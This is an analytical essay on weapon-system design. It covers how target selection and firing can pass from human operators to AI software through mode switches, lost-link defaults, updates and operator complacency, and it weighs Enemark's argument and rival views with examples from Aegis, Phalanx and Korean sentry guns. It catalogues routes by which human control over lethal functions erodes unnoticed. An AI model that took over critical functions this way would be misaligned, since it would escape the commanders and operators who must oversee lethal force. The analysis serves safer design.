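# Designing weapon systems so that control of critical functions cannot pass silently from humans to AI

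## Critical functions, control modes and the ways control can pass to software

A weapon system is a weapon together with the sensors, computers, launchers and communication links it needs to work. In many such systems, either a person or software can choose the target and fire at it, and a design feature such as a switch, a menu setting or a few lines of code determines which does so at a given moment. For example, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used against airborne threats since 1980, can search, track, fire and check the result without operator input during the engagement. A simple sensor and a fixed rule can trigger a weapon without AI, but AI lets software do this against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of surroundings.

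The design problem is how to stop the choice of target and the use of force from passing to software without anyone deciding or noticing. One approach is to build the weapon so that it cannot complete these functions without a human act. Another allows the functions to be switched between human and software control, but protects the switch with interlocks (devices or rules that block an action until a separate condition holds), displays, records and limits on who may change the setting. Governments have not settled on either approach. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack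 of binding treaty* (2026). Much of the argument concerns "meaningful human control", a standard with no agreed definition.

### The steps of an attack

An attack by a hypothetical armed drone that patrols a road looking for enemy tanks has six steps. In detection, a camera and a processor pick out a moving object against the background. In identification, a person or a program assigns the object to a category, such as a particular type of tank. Selection means choosing to attack this tank rather than the one behind it, or none. Someone then has to authorise the strike, judging that it is lawful and within orders. Release launches the missile. Abort means calling off the attack, which may be possible until release or, with some munitions, for a short time afterwards.

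*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) follows a target through the stages of NATO targeting doctrine. In a planned attack, staff describe a candidate target, check the intelligence behind it, review whether it is a lawful military objective, rank it against others and put it on a list for crews to strike. The crew must then confirm that the object they have found is the one on the list. When a target turns up without warning, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally. Sari concludes that selection is a repeated narrowing of a pool of candidates rather than a single choice, and that a machine could in principle take over any activity in the sequence. Control over selection can therefore pass to software one activity at a time rather than all at once.

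The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 to distinguish the automated functions that raise legal and ethical concern from the many that do not. In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), "select" covers searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target, and "attack" covers using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC (2026) still pairs the two functions, now as "select and engage". On the drone, detection, identification and selection all belong to "select", and release belongs to "attack". Authorising and aborting are points where a person can step in, and the definition does not list them as functions. A weapon counts as autonomous when it can get from detection to release without anyone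 stepping in. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations who gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2023, puts take-off, landing, navigation and manoeuvring among the non-critical functions of an armed drone (Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*).

A weapon can steer itself onto a target without having selected it. If the crew picks out a particular tank and the missile only locks on to it, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) does not count the missile as autonomous. The case is different if the crew tells a drone to strike any tank of a given type within ten kilometres. The software then selects the individual tank, and a match between sensor readings and a stored "target profile" (a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed) triggers the strike.

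States disagree about how early in the sequence the critical functions begin. Britain argued in 2018 that automating detection does not raise the difficulties that automating selection may. In May 2025 the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the CCW, dropped the word "identify" from its draft characterisation of these weapons. By December the word was back in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), which described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A draft of June 2026 kept it, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a final report from the group's 2026 meetings, which ended on 4 September. States disagree partly because delegates mean different things by "identify". Sari finds at least five senses in the group's records, from picking up an object on a sensor to ruling that it is a lawful target.

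Suppose software draws a box around every tank in a drone's video and a person picks one. Under the ICRC's 2016 list, the software has already taken over part of a critical function, but under a definition that counts only the final choice, it has not. The ICRC's broader list is probably safer for designers to follow, because a person cannot properly weigh what the software has failed to show or has mislabelled.

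### Four control modes

A control mode is a setting that determines which functions people perform and which software performs. Four modes cover most of the important cases for the drone.

In manual mode, the operator watches the video, chooses a tank and fires. In approval mode, the software proposes a tank, and nothing happens until the operator fires. Enemark calls this a "green-light" arrangement, with a presumption against attack. Veto mode, his "red-light" arrangement, reverses that presumption. The software picks the tank and fires when a set time runs out, unless the operator stops it. In unsupervised mode, the software selects and fires with nobody in a position to intervene.

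Even then, people have set limits beforehand, such as the kind of target, the area and the duration. But the environment triggers the weapon, and *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a core problem that the user therefore does not know or choose the specific target, or when or where the weapon will strike. The Israeli-made Harpy works in roughly this way. It flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source. Its operation is limited in time and area, but it needs no link to an operator.

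| Control mode | Who selects | Who fires | If the operator does nothing | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Human | Human | No attack | In the loop |
| Approval | Software proposes, human accepts or refuses | Human | No attack | In the loop |
| Veto | Software | Software | Attack | On the loop |
| Unsupervised | Software | Software | Attack | Out of the loop |

The step from approval to veto is the biggest because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If an operator hesitates, looks away or loses track of events, the attack does not go ahead in approval mode, but it does in veto mode.

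Veto mode also depends on conditions that no setting can guarantee. For supervision "on the loop", the ICRC requires that the operator understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a communication link or a physical control. If any of these is missing, veto mode is in practice unsupervised mode, even if the screen still shows veto mode. The ICRC (2019) described on-the-loop supervision, with the ability to deactivate the weapon, as an absolute minimum, and added that the design must allow timely intervention.

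The loop labels are common shorthand, but they lose information because "in the loop" covers both an operator who found the tank and one who accepted a suggestion. Other scales have a similar weakness. In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), Hayir describes a popular scale with four levels (human-operated, human-delegated, human-supervised and fully autonomous) and objects that the functions of one weapon need not all be at the same level. A House of Lords committee made the same point in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, saying that autonomy can be present in some critical functions and absent from others.

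More important for design, the labels describe a weapon's current setting rather than the machine itself. The ICRC's 2025 paper allows for this by including existing weapons that merely "have modes that function in this manner". Its 2016 paper mentions sentry weapons, used to guard borders and facilities, that may have been able to select and attack people on their own but apparently still required a remote operator to start an attack. The hypothetical drone could switch from approval mode to veto mode within minutes, with the same airframe, missile and crew. Asking whether it "is" an autonomous weapon is therefore less useful to a designer than asking which settings it has and what can move it from one to another.

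### Who performs, who switches and who can see

Three questions about the drone are easy to confuse. The first is who or what performs each function. That person or software is called the function-performer. In approval mode, the operator performs the release and so is its function-performer.

Switching authority is the right and the technical ability to change the control mode. The operator, a commander in another country, a maintenance engineer with a laptop, or the software itself could hold it. Engineers call automation adaptable when a person decides to change the division of work, and adaptive when the system decides. The right and the ability may also be held separately. For example, a commander may be entitled to forbid veto mode but have no means of locking it out, while an engineer may be able to enable it without being authorized to.

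If nothing indicates that the drone has switched from approval mode to veto mode, the operator may go on believing that it is in approval mode. This kind of false belief about a system's control mode is called mode confusion. The operator thinks that waiting is safe, but in veto mode the drone will fire the missile unless the operator stops it. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a crew that relies on the drone to protect a convoy by itself, but has left it in approval mode, gets no protection.

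The answers to these questions are largely independent. For example, a person may have performed every release for a year even though someone else could have ended that arrangement with one command.

### Five routes by which control passes

A transfer of control is a change in who or what performs a critical function. The transfer is silent if nobody deliberately authorised it, if the people responsible cannot see it, or if it leaves no record. This is a broad working definition, and "silent transfer" is not an established term in law or doctrine.

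The simplest way for control to pass to software is a deliberate change of mode. For example, with a dozen tanks approaching, a commander orders a drone switched from approval mode to veto mode. The change is not silent if the commander has the authority to make it, the display shows the new mode, and a log records when the change was made and who ordered it. The same change becomes silent when the operator on the next shift takes over the drone and finds no sign of it.

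Control can also pass through a lost-link default, the action a weapon is designed to take when it loses contact with its operator. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, for example, the drone may be programmed to continue hunting tanks on its own. A default of flying home or circling would transfer only navigation to software, and nobody would exercise the critical functions. The ICRC's 2016 paper lists operation in "communications denied" environments among the military motives for more autonomy, which gives militaries a reason to choose a default that continues the attack. Whoever approved the design authorised this transfer in advance, but the operator loses sight of the drone as it happens. The transfer is therefore silent unless the crew knew the default before launch and the drone keeps a record.

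Third, control can pass to software as a side effect of another command. For example, an operator presses "protect convoy" to bring a drone closer to friendly vehicles, not knowing that the command also permits the software to fire. This is silent by the definition even if a log records the command, because nobody deliberately authorised the transfer.

Software and configuration updates can also pass control to software. An overnight update could change what the drone does when the operator fails to answer a proposal within ten seconds, from "hold fire" to "fire", while the screen still reads "approval". The ICRC's 2016 paper distinguishes human control at three stages: development and programming, activation, and operation. An update is made at the first stage but changes what the controls do during operation, and the people who write it may never meet the crew. The crew sees no sign of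 the change even when the contractor keeps perfect records. An update might instead widen the target profile to include trucks. Strictly, no function has then passed to the software, but it now selects targets from a category that the crew never chose.

The fifth route is gradual hollowing out, in which the operator still approves each attack but stops judging the targets. For example, the drone proposes forty tanks in an hour and the operator presses "fire" forty times. Sari observes that automated processes may narrow the operator's decision to confirmation. The ICRC lists over-reliance on the output of decision-support software, which advises people but applies no force itself, among the risks of military AI. Enemark attributes excessive trust partly to complacency and partly to overload. When overloaded in a fast and confusing situation, people may feel they have no choice but to accept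 the software's output.

Hollowing out is silent, but it differs in kind from the other routes because the change is in the operator. A mode change, a lost link, a side effect and an update each give some setting or piece of code a new effect at a definite moment, and a designer can in principle block, display or log that event. Hollowing out has no such event to detect, since the display correctly shows "approval", the log correctly shows that a human fired, and a human press still satisfies the interlock. Evidence of hollowing out has to come from operators' behaviour, such as how long they look, how often they refuse and whether they catch a wrong proposal.

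If the operator would have accepted any tank the software proposed, then the software selected the target, which is the reason to count this as a transfer of control. One could still dispute that it is a transfer, because the operator performs the release, and quick agreement with a good proposal may be sound judgement.

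## The argument that an easy switch weakens human control

In his 2023 evidence to a House of Lords committee, Christian Enemark argued that human control over a weapon is less meaningful when people can hand its critical functions to AI by flicking a switch. He thinks the switch matters even if a drone's operator judges every target carefully and nobody ever uses it. If he is right, designers have a reason to prefer human-only functions, which the weapon cannot complete without a human act, over functions that people may switch to AI under safeguards.

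### Enemark's argument

Enemark lists five indicators of meaningful human control. First, people control the weapon's critical functions. Second, they can act in time to prevent or limit the harm when the AI makes a mistake. Third, they do not trust the AI too much. Fourth, someone can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing. A scapegoat named in advance who could neither understand nor stop what the AI was doing does not meet this condition. Fifth, human control is built into the weapon's design.

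The argument about switches is part of his explanation of the design indicator. It can be set out in numbered steps:

1. If either a human or an AI can perform a critical function, keeping it in human hands is only a choice about how to use the weapon.
2. People can change a choice more easily than they can change an engineered feature.
3. At some point, people will be tempted to release the weapon from human restraint.
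4. Control that people can easily give away is less meaningful than control that they cannot, even before they give it away.
5. Therefore, human control over a weapon with an instant switch is less meaningful than control over a weapon whose critical functions only a human can perform.

He mentions temptation only in passing, but examples of it are easy to find. Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a later article on armed drones that accompany a piloted fighter, cites a press report of a 2022 speech by a Raytheon vice-president. The executive reportedly said that AI might allow a pilot to send drones close to an enemy position and "have them just fire at will".

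The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which he assumes without defending. The premise seems right insofar as people usually judge a safeguard by how it would hold up under pressure. A bank vault that one guard can open alone is less secure than one that needs two keys, even on nights when nobody steals anything. Someone could object that control depends only on who is doing the job now, so a drone in approval mode is under its operator's control today, whatever a commander may order tomorrow. The vault example counts against that view, but the premise doesn't specify how much control an easy switch removes.

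Enemark states the design requirement more firmly in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* (2023), which says that a human should be "indispensable as a part of system design" to the technical operation of the critical functions. The *Loyal Wingmen* article is more cautious. It says that if a drone's critical functions require human involvement, people can begin to regard it as under meaningful human control, but humans also need time to check the AI's work and override it.

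The word "indispensable" is hard to reconcile with what Enemark told the committee about "green-light" and "red-light" arrangements, which correspond to approval mode and veto mode. He recommends the green light where excessive trust in AI is the greater danger, and accepts the red light where a long opportunity to intervene matters less. He accepts looser control more readily when the target is an object such as an incoming missile, and when few civilians are nearby, as is usual at sea and in the air. In some situations, he thinks neither arrangement is safe enough.

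Yet under a red light the software fires if the operator does nothing, so no human is indispensable to the release. Taken literally, the principle he published in November 2023 rules out an arrangement he had accepted in March. He may mean only that a human must be indispensable somewhere, such as in activating the weapon, but almost any weapon would meet that standard because somebody has to turn it on. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes a similar problem with adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets it is "in the loop" if the process in question is driving the car, but only "on the loop" if the process is keeping a safe speed and distance. A designer who promises a human-only function therefore has to say exactly where the function begins and ends.

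If the surroundings determine which arrangement is acceptable, a drone that flies from the open sea to a coastal city ought to change from red light to green light on the way, which requires a switch or something like one. Enemark writes of different systems meeting the standard in different ways, which suggests separate weapons with fixed arrangements. He also wants a weapon under looser control to stay where there are few civilians, or to be quickly removable if that changes. Separate weapons would avoid the switch, but a military would have to buy more of them and have the right one in the right place.

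Enemark's example of the Harpy, a munition that hunts for radar signals, concerns a different mistake. In his account, the Harpy has no switch, only fixed limits on area and time. If people come near the radar after launch, the Harpy apparently does not deactivate itself, and operators may be unable to deactivate it remotely. In his view, these limits restrain the weapon but do not put it under meaningful human control.

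### An illustration with invented numbers

Even a small temptation to switch modes might matter if it recurs often. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 200 moments in a war when someone in a unit is under pressure to move a drone from approval mode to veto mode, and that each time there is an independent 1% chance that they do it. The chance that nobody ever switches is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one switch is about 87%.

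If the change needs new parts, an engineer and several weeks of work, the chance at each moment might fall to 0.01%. The chance of at least one change over the same 200 moments would then be about 2%. With a chance *p* at each of *n* moments, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A unit with a 1% chance at each moment would probably switch at some point in the war, even though it would look well disciplined on almost any day.

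The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the 200 moments are independent. If one order from headquarters settled the matter for all of them, the chance would be 1%. On the other hand, a unit that has switched once without trouble may be readier to do so again. The calculation also treats every switch as a failure, although some might be justified. Above all, it assumes that the harder change is a hundred times less likely, and Enemark offers no evidence for the size of that difference.

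### Control by design and control in use

Control by design here means that a machine is built so that it cannot select or attack a target without a person, as with a drone that has no means of firing by itself. Control in use means that people keep those functions to themselves on a machine that could perform them. For example, a drone that could fire by itself may stay in approval mode because its commander has ordered it.

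The terms can cause confusion because people who want less human involvement also appeal to design. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines US policy and distinguishes "control-by-design" from direct control. Engineers exercise control-by-design by verifying and testing a weapon until people can trust it to work as intended. Direct control concerns how far the weapon depends on an operator, who may for instance be able to override it. A thoroughly tested weapon might need no operator during an attack. Two designers could therefore both claim to have built in human control, even though only one of their weapons needs an operator.

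### Rival views of where control lies

In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, describes the control mode as a setting. His example is C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". Cox argues that definitions based on the degree of human involvement are too imprecise, because one weapon can fit several categories, and that states are unlikely to agree on binding limits until they have better definitions. He does not argue that operators should be able to choose the mode, but his description could easily lead to the view that commanders should choose it as the situation requires.

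Cox also says that humans make C-RAM's targeting decisions even when it fires automatically, because software engineers have already put their judgment into the program. If so, switching to automatic mode moves the decision from one human, the operator, to another, the programmer. But his example also gives Enemark's argument some support. If a weapon's category depends on what the operator prefers today, an inspector cannot determine it by examining the weapon, whereas a human-only function is a property of the machine.

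Michael Horowitz, whose former office at the Pentagon rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, places the decisive human judgment before launch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Horowitz (2025) imagines a missile for use where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target with a computer vision program. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks the commander and the operator have both exercised judgment, and that a human is still accountable for the attack. He rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones.

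Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a last-minute human override the least reliable way to correct the software's errors. He describes a combat zone where soldiers know little about a threat except that it is linked to a white van. Anyone who sees a white van must weigh the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants the military to settle that balance in advance, in line with its doctrine and the law, and build it into the system. He argues that an operator under extreme time pressure has no more information than the software and is worse at processing it. He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong rather than approve each attack.

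Santoro and Enemark both stress design, but Santoro would design the weapon to depend less on the person at the moment of firing. He anticipates the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model trained on past data, and reasonably asks why a stressed human would do any better. But his answer works best when the software can detect that a case is unusual. Otherwise, it may treat a white van full of children like any other white van, and an operator monitoring overall patterns may see nothing wrong until after the strike.

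The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He argues that users can control such a weapon by limiting in advance what it may do and by tying each deployment to a definite human decision. In his view, a weapon controlled this way is "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading". He describes some stricter accounts of meaningful human control as "bans in disguise", because they would never permit a weapon to operate fully autonomously.

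Another proposal is to replace control with command. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows a model from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive to say which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that acts too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. The commander would first practise with the system in simulations that slow it down or speed it up to a human pace. Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and patients and doctors struggle to discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine's side of the agreement will not change.

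*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from "mission command", the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. In its fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to message the commander, but the message fails and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

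Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But if the vehicle were an armed drone and the commander had limited which targets it could attack, the failed message would have removed the human decision exactly where the commander had asked for one. Approval afterwards could not undo a strike.

If judgment before launch is enough, a switch is one more thing for people to judge, and premise 4 is much weaker. But these proposals depend on the limits people set staying in place. If a junior officer can widen a directive's target list mid-mission with two taps on a screen, the care taken in writing the directive matters less. Enemark's worry then applies to changing the limits instead of switching the mode.

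### The human act may be empty

Requiring someone to press a button before a weapon can fire does not ensure that they think about the decision. In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the US delegation to the UN expert group objected that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgment. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, similarly complains that "human in the loop" sets no minimum for how much the human must contribute. He would keep meaningful human control as the standard but have the military establish it in various ways at different stages of development and use.

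Enemark can accept this, because design is only one of his five indicators. An operator who trusts the software blindly, or has no time to check it, does not meet the others. He suggests limiting how fast the AI processes information so that people can keep up, although in the *Loyal Wingmen* article he concedes that this could conflict with the need to outpace an enemy. The reply makes his conclusion more modest. A human-only function can contribute to meaningful control, but by itself it may do little more than provide someone to blame.

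Requiring an operator to press a button has some value even if the operator does it without thinking, because the weapon will not fire if the operator is dead, asleep or cut off by jamming. The requirement protects less well against inattention, and experiments on how readily operators defer to machines help indicate how serious that weakness is.

Heller (2023) questions whether the human act is worth protecting. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, and he expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the laws of war better than humans do. If he is right, handing control to the machine could save civilians.

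Enemark replies to arguments of this kind that a comparison with people's poor record ignores their potential to improve. Enemark also argues that faster attacks and counterattacks might cause wars to escalate, and that the extra violence could outweigh any reduction in wrongful deaths per incident. A further reply is that a person can judge who is carrying a rifle and why, disobey a bad rule, or show mercy to an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill. The points about outcomes are predictions, as is Heller's, and Enemark acknowledges that such claims are hard to substantiate. The switch argument cannot settle this dispute, because one of its premises is that human control is worth having.

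### Removing the switch may cost lives

A ship under attack by many missiles at once is the hardest case for Enemark's argument. Horowitz explains that a human normally controls the Phalanx gun directly but can turn on an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. To use invented numbers again, if eight missiles arrive over forty seconds and an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot, the operator can deal with only four of them.

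Without the switch, the navy would have to choose between a gun that is always manual and one that is always automatic. The manual gun would let missiles through. The automatic gun could fire by itself even on quiet days, when an aircraft on the radar is much more likely to be friendly or civilian. Over the life of the ship, the gun with a switch leaves more decisions to humans than the automatic one.

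By his own criteria, Enemark could accept automatic fire in this case, since the targets are missiles and few civilians are likely to be nearby. The objection therefore succeeds, but only for a narrow class of weapons. It is much weaker for a drone that hunts tanks, where a slow operator usually loses a target rather than a ship. This limit will be hard to enforce, though, because a commander whose convoy is under fire can also say that people will die unless the drone starts firing by itself, and may be right. Designers can help by restricting what the switch does, for example with an automatic mode that responds only to objects approaching the ship at missile speed.

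### Engineers can change engineered features

Premise 2 distinguishes choices from engineered features, but software makes the distinction less clear. Horowitz discusses "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed aircraft designed to fly with a human pilot who oversees their use of force. He then imagines a second generation whose updated software lets them find and attack enemy bombers on their own. If only code prevents an aircraft from attacking on its own, whoever can load new code has a kind of switch.

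The premise still holds, but as a matter of degree. An update that needs six months of testing and several signatures is harder to make in a moment of anger or fear than a change of mode on the operator's screen. A designer should therefore ask how long a change would take, how many people would have to agree, what equipment they would need and who would notice. A feature may count as human-only with respect to a tired operator, who cannot change it, but not with respect to the manufacturer, who can.

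An update can also affect far more weapons than a switch. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a flick of the switch at each of 200 moments changes two drones on average, if each flick changes one drone. A 0.01% chance of an update at each moment produces an average of 0.02 updates, or ten changed drones if each update reaches a fleet of 500. Although rarer, updates would change more drones on average in any fleet larger than 100. Making a change difficult is therefore not enough if a single change reaches every weapon.

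### The same switch can return control to a human

Enemark himself sees an advantage in letting people take control back. In the *Loyal Wingmen* article, a pilot flying near armed drones could take over their functions from the AI if necessary. The short radio link would be harder to jam than a connection to a distant base, and it would avoid a delay of a few seconds, during which a civilian could enter the target area. Without such a switch, a pilot might be unable to stop the software from attacking the wrong aircraft.

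This objection assumes that the software can attack by itself. If only a human can select the target and release the missile, nobody needs to take those functions back. For weapons with an automatic mode, a designer can make switching to manual easier than switching to automatic. One person might be able to return the drone to manual mode at once, while switching it to automatic might require two people and a delay. Enemark's premises concern only how easily people can give control away, so they are compatible with making control easy to take back.

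Even when control is easy to take back, someone must be ready to take it. Enemark cites an analyst who doubts that fighter pilots in action would have time to manage semi-autonomous drones. He also cites reports about Tempest, a fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing. Sensors in the pilot's helmet would monitor brain signals, and the AI could take over if the pilot was overwhelmed or unconscious. That is sensible if the AI only keeps the aircraft flying. If it also took over the weapons, the critical functions would pass to software without anyone touching a switch, when the pilot was least able to notice or object.

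### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general theory of meaningful human control, with two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the *tracing* condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

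A system can meet the tracking condition without a human performing every critical function. An operator who approves each target without looking may meet it less well than software that holds fire when civilians appear. The Harpy, as Enemark describes it, meets it poorly because its attack doesn't change when people arrive near the radar. A switch can improve tracking if it lets a commander return a drone to approval mode when refugees appear on the road, but it can weaken tracking if the drone stays in veto mode after the emergency has passed.

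One could apply the condition to the switch as well as the weapon. A drone should then enter veto mode only for reasons that its commanders would endorse on reflection, and leave it when those reasons no longer hold. An unguarded switch does badly on this test because an operator can use it as easily out of boredom as when facing a dozen tanks. This argument supports much of Enemark's conclusion without relying on premise 4.

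Wood denies that control requires tracking in this sense. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, even though a visiting colleague needs it warm because of a medical condition. The thermostat has not responded to the owner's moral reason for heating the room. Wood says that the owner still controls it, even if the owner can adjust it only in the early morning, and has simply failed to think of the colleague. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that flies for hours, because the owner could have remembered the visit that morning, while a commander cannot know at launch who will walk up to a radar station in the third hour.

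Tracing is easier to reconcile with deliberate switching. If a commander understands veto mode, orders it and logs the order, investigators can easily find a responsible person. This may even be easier than with a permanently automatic weapon that hundreds of engineers helped to build. A silent transfer is a much bigger problem. Suppose that an overnight update changes what the drone does in approval mode. The programmer who knows the new code has never heard of the convoy or the road, and the operator, who knows the road, does not know the code. Investigators might find both names in the records but nobody who was in a position to understand what the drone would do.

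## How weapons in service change who selects and fires

Navies have used weapons that sailors can switch between human and automatic fire since the 1980s, so the kind of switch that worries Enemark is fairly common. Scharre (2018), an analyst who earlier led the group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons, says that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire by themselves under human supervision, such as Aegis and the Patriot missile system. For some newer guns and drones, the manufacturer decides in software whether a person has to approve each shot. The public evidence is weaker for newer weapons. Training texts describe the naval systems, but the evidence about drones in Ukraine comes mostly from interviews and wreckage.

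### Aegis and its pre-set rules

Aegis combines a radar, computers and missile launchers to defend warships and the aircraft carriers they escort. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as covering everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets at once. No crew could assess that many objects during a missile attack, so officers set beforehand how the computers will treat particular kinds of object.

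According to *Fire Control Systems*, an older US Navy training text, operators use "doctrine statements" to control the radar, decision and weapon-control programs, and to define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. As a hypothetical example, a statement might cover any object that approaches from the north at more than 250 metres per second, flies below 100 metres and does not answer a request to identify itself.

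In his book *Army of None*, Scharre describes four Aegis settings. In Manual, a person engages each radar contact directly. In Semi-Auto, Aegis calculates how to hit the target, but a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but someone must still act before the ship launches a missile. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the conditions unless the crew stops it. Semi-Auto and Auto SM are therefore forms of approval mode, and Auto-Special is veto mode. The names could easily mislead a tired sailor, because "Auto" appears in both Auto SM, which requires someone to act before firing, and Auto-Special, which does not.

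An Auto-Special statement can be active for a long time without any effect. When an object meets its conditions, the software fires without anyone touching a control. This is not a silent transfer if the crew knows which statements are active, since someone chose them deliberately. But a relief crew that learns only the name of the mode does not know what the software can fire at. If an officer raised the altitude limit in the invented statement from 100 metres to 10,000, the software could fire at many more kinds of aircraft while the mode stayed the same.

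According to Scharre, a ship's officers work out the statements in advance and the captain approves them, so senior people on board have the authority to change the division of work. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat-system manuals in general, requires manuals to explain how manually entered doctrine adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions. It also calls for a description of the system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semiautomatic or automatic operation.

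Aegis also has a physical key that operates the Fire Inhibit Switch. In the safe position, the switch prevents the weapons from firing in hardware, regardless of the software's output. In the armed position, it permits firing in every mode, so the key does not determine who selects the target. Turning the key to "armed" lets the software fire if an Auto-Special statement is active, but in Manual it only lets the crew fire.

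Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviewed its commander. His account is good evidence of how the Navy teaches crews to use the system, but weaker evidence of what crews do when missiles are approaching or how often captains use Auto-Special at sea.

### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other weapons. It selects targets by their movement and does not identify what they are. According to public descriptions, its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it could still manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits. The gun cannot query an aircraft to find out whether it is friendly. Operators can adjust the speed limits, so they can change what the gun will select without changing its mode.

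In automatic mode, the gun fires at an object that passes these tests. In manual mode, it searches and tracks in the same way, but a sailor at a control panel must give the command to fire. The same crew can therefore switch between modes in seconds, without installing anything.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, as an Iraqi missile headed towards it. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in its automatic target-acquisition mode. It fixed on the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. The Pentagon later described the incident in a report on depleted uranium, the metal in the rounds. The sailors did not choose to fire at the chaff or the Missouri, although somebody on the Jarrett had presumably chosen the automatic mode.

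Outsiders know which mode was used in this case because the Pentagon published it. A burst looks the same whether a sailor or the computer ordered it. When the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile with its Phalanx in January 2024, film of the interception could not have shown which of them ordered the burst.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, would not count this gun as an autonomous weapon even in automatic mode. He puts the rapid response to incoming missiles in a separate category, human-machine teaming. Like Cox and Horowitz, he locates human control in what people do before the weapon fires. He also warns against keeping the authority to release such weapons at an unnecessarily high level of command, which makes sense for the Phalanx because a ship under attack has no time to wait for a senior commander's approval. But calling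 this teaming does not change who fires, and the important fact for a designer is that a sailor at a panel can switch the release from a person to a computer.

### South Korean sentry guns

South Korean companies have built two well-known sentry guns that detect people at a distance. Samsung Techwin developed the older one, the SGR-A1, for the border with North Korea. It is a machine gun with cameras and tracking software, and accounts conflict on whether it can fire without a human decision. In 2007, Jean Kumagai reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision to shoot, although a Samsung engineer thought a human should make the final decision. In 2010, when South Korea was trying out the guns in the demilitarised zone, a company spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the guns could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

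Both statements could be true. The company may have removed the automatic mode before the trial, or left it in the software and disabled it on the guns it delivered. Or the spokesman may have been describing how soldiers would use the gun. The evidence supports little more than the ICRC's cautious wording on sentry weapons in 2016. No public source establishes who could turn an automatic mode back on, if one remained.

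The evidence on the Super aEgis II is a little better. This heavy machine gun turret, made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, can find and lock on to a person more than two kilometres away in the dark. The often-repeated account of why it needs human permission to fire goes back to a 2015 BBC Future article by the journalist Simon Parkin, who visited the company. Jungsuk Park, a DoDAAM engineer, told him that the original version had an auto-firing system, and that all of the company's customers had asked for safeguards because they worried that the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the firing function and then give a manual input to let the gun shoot.

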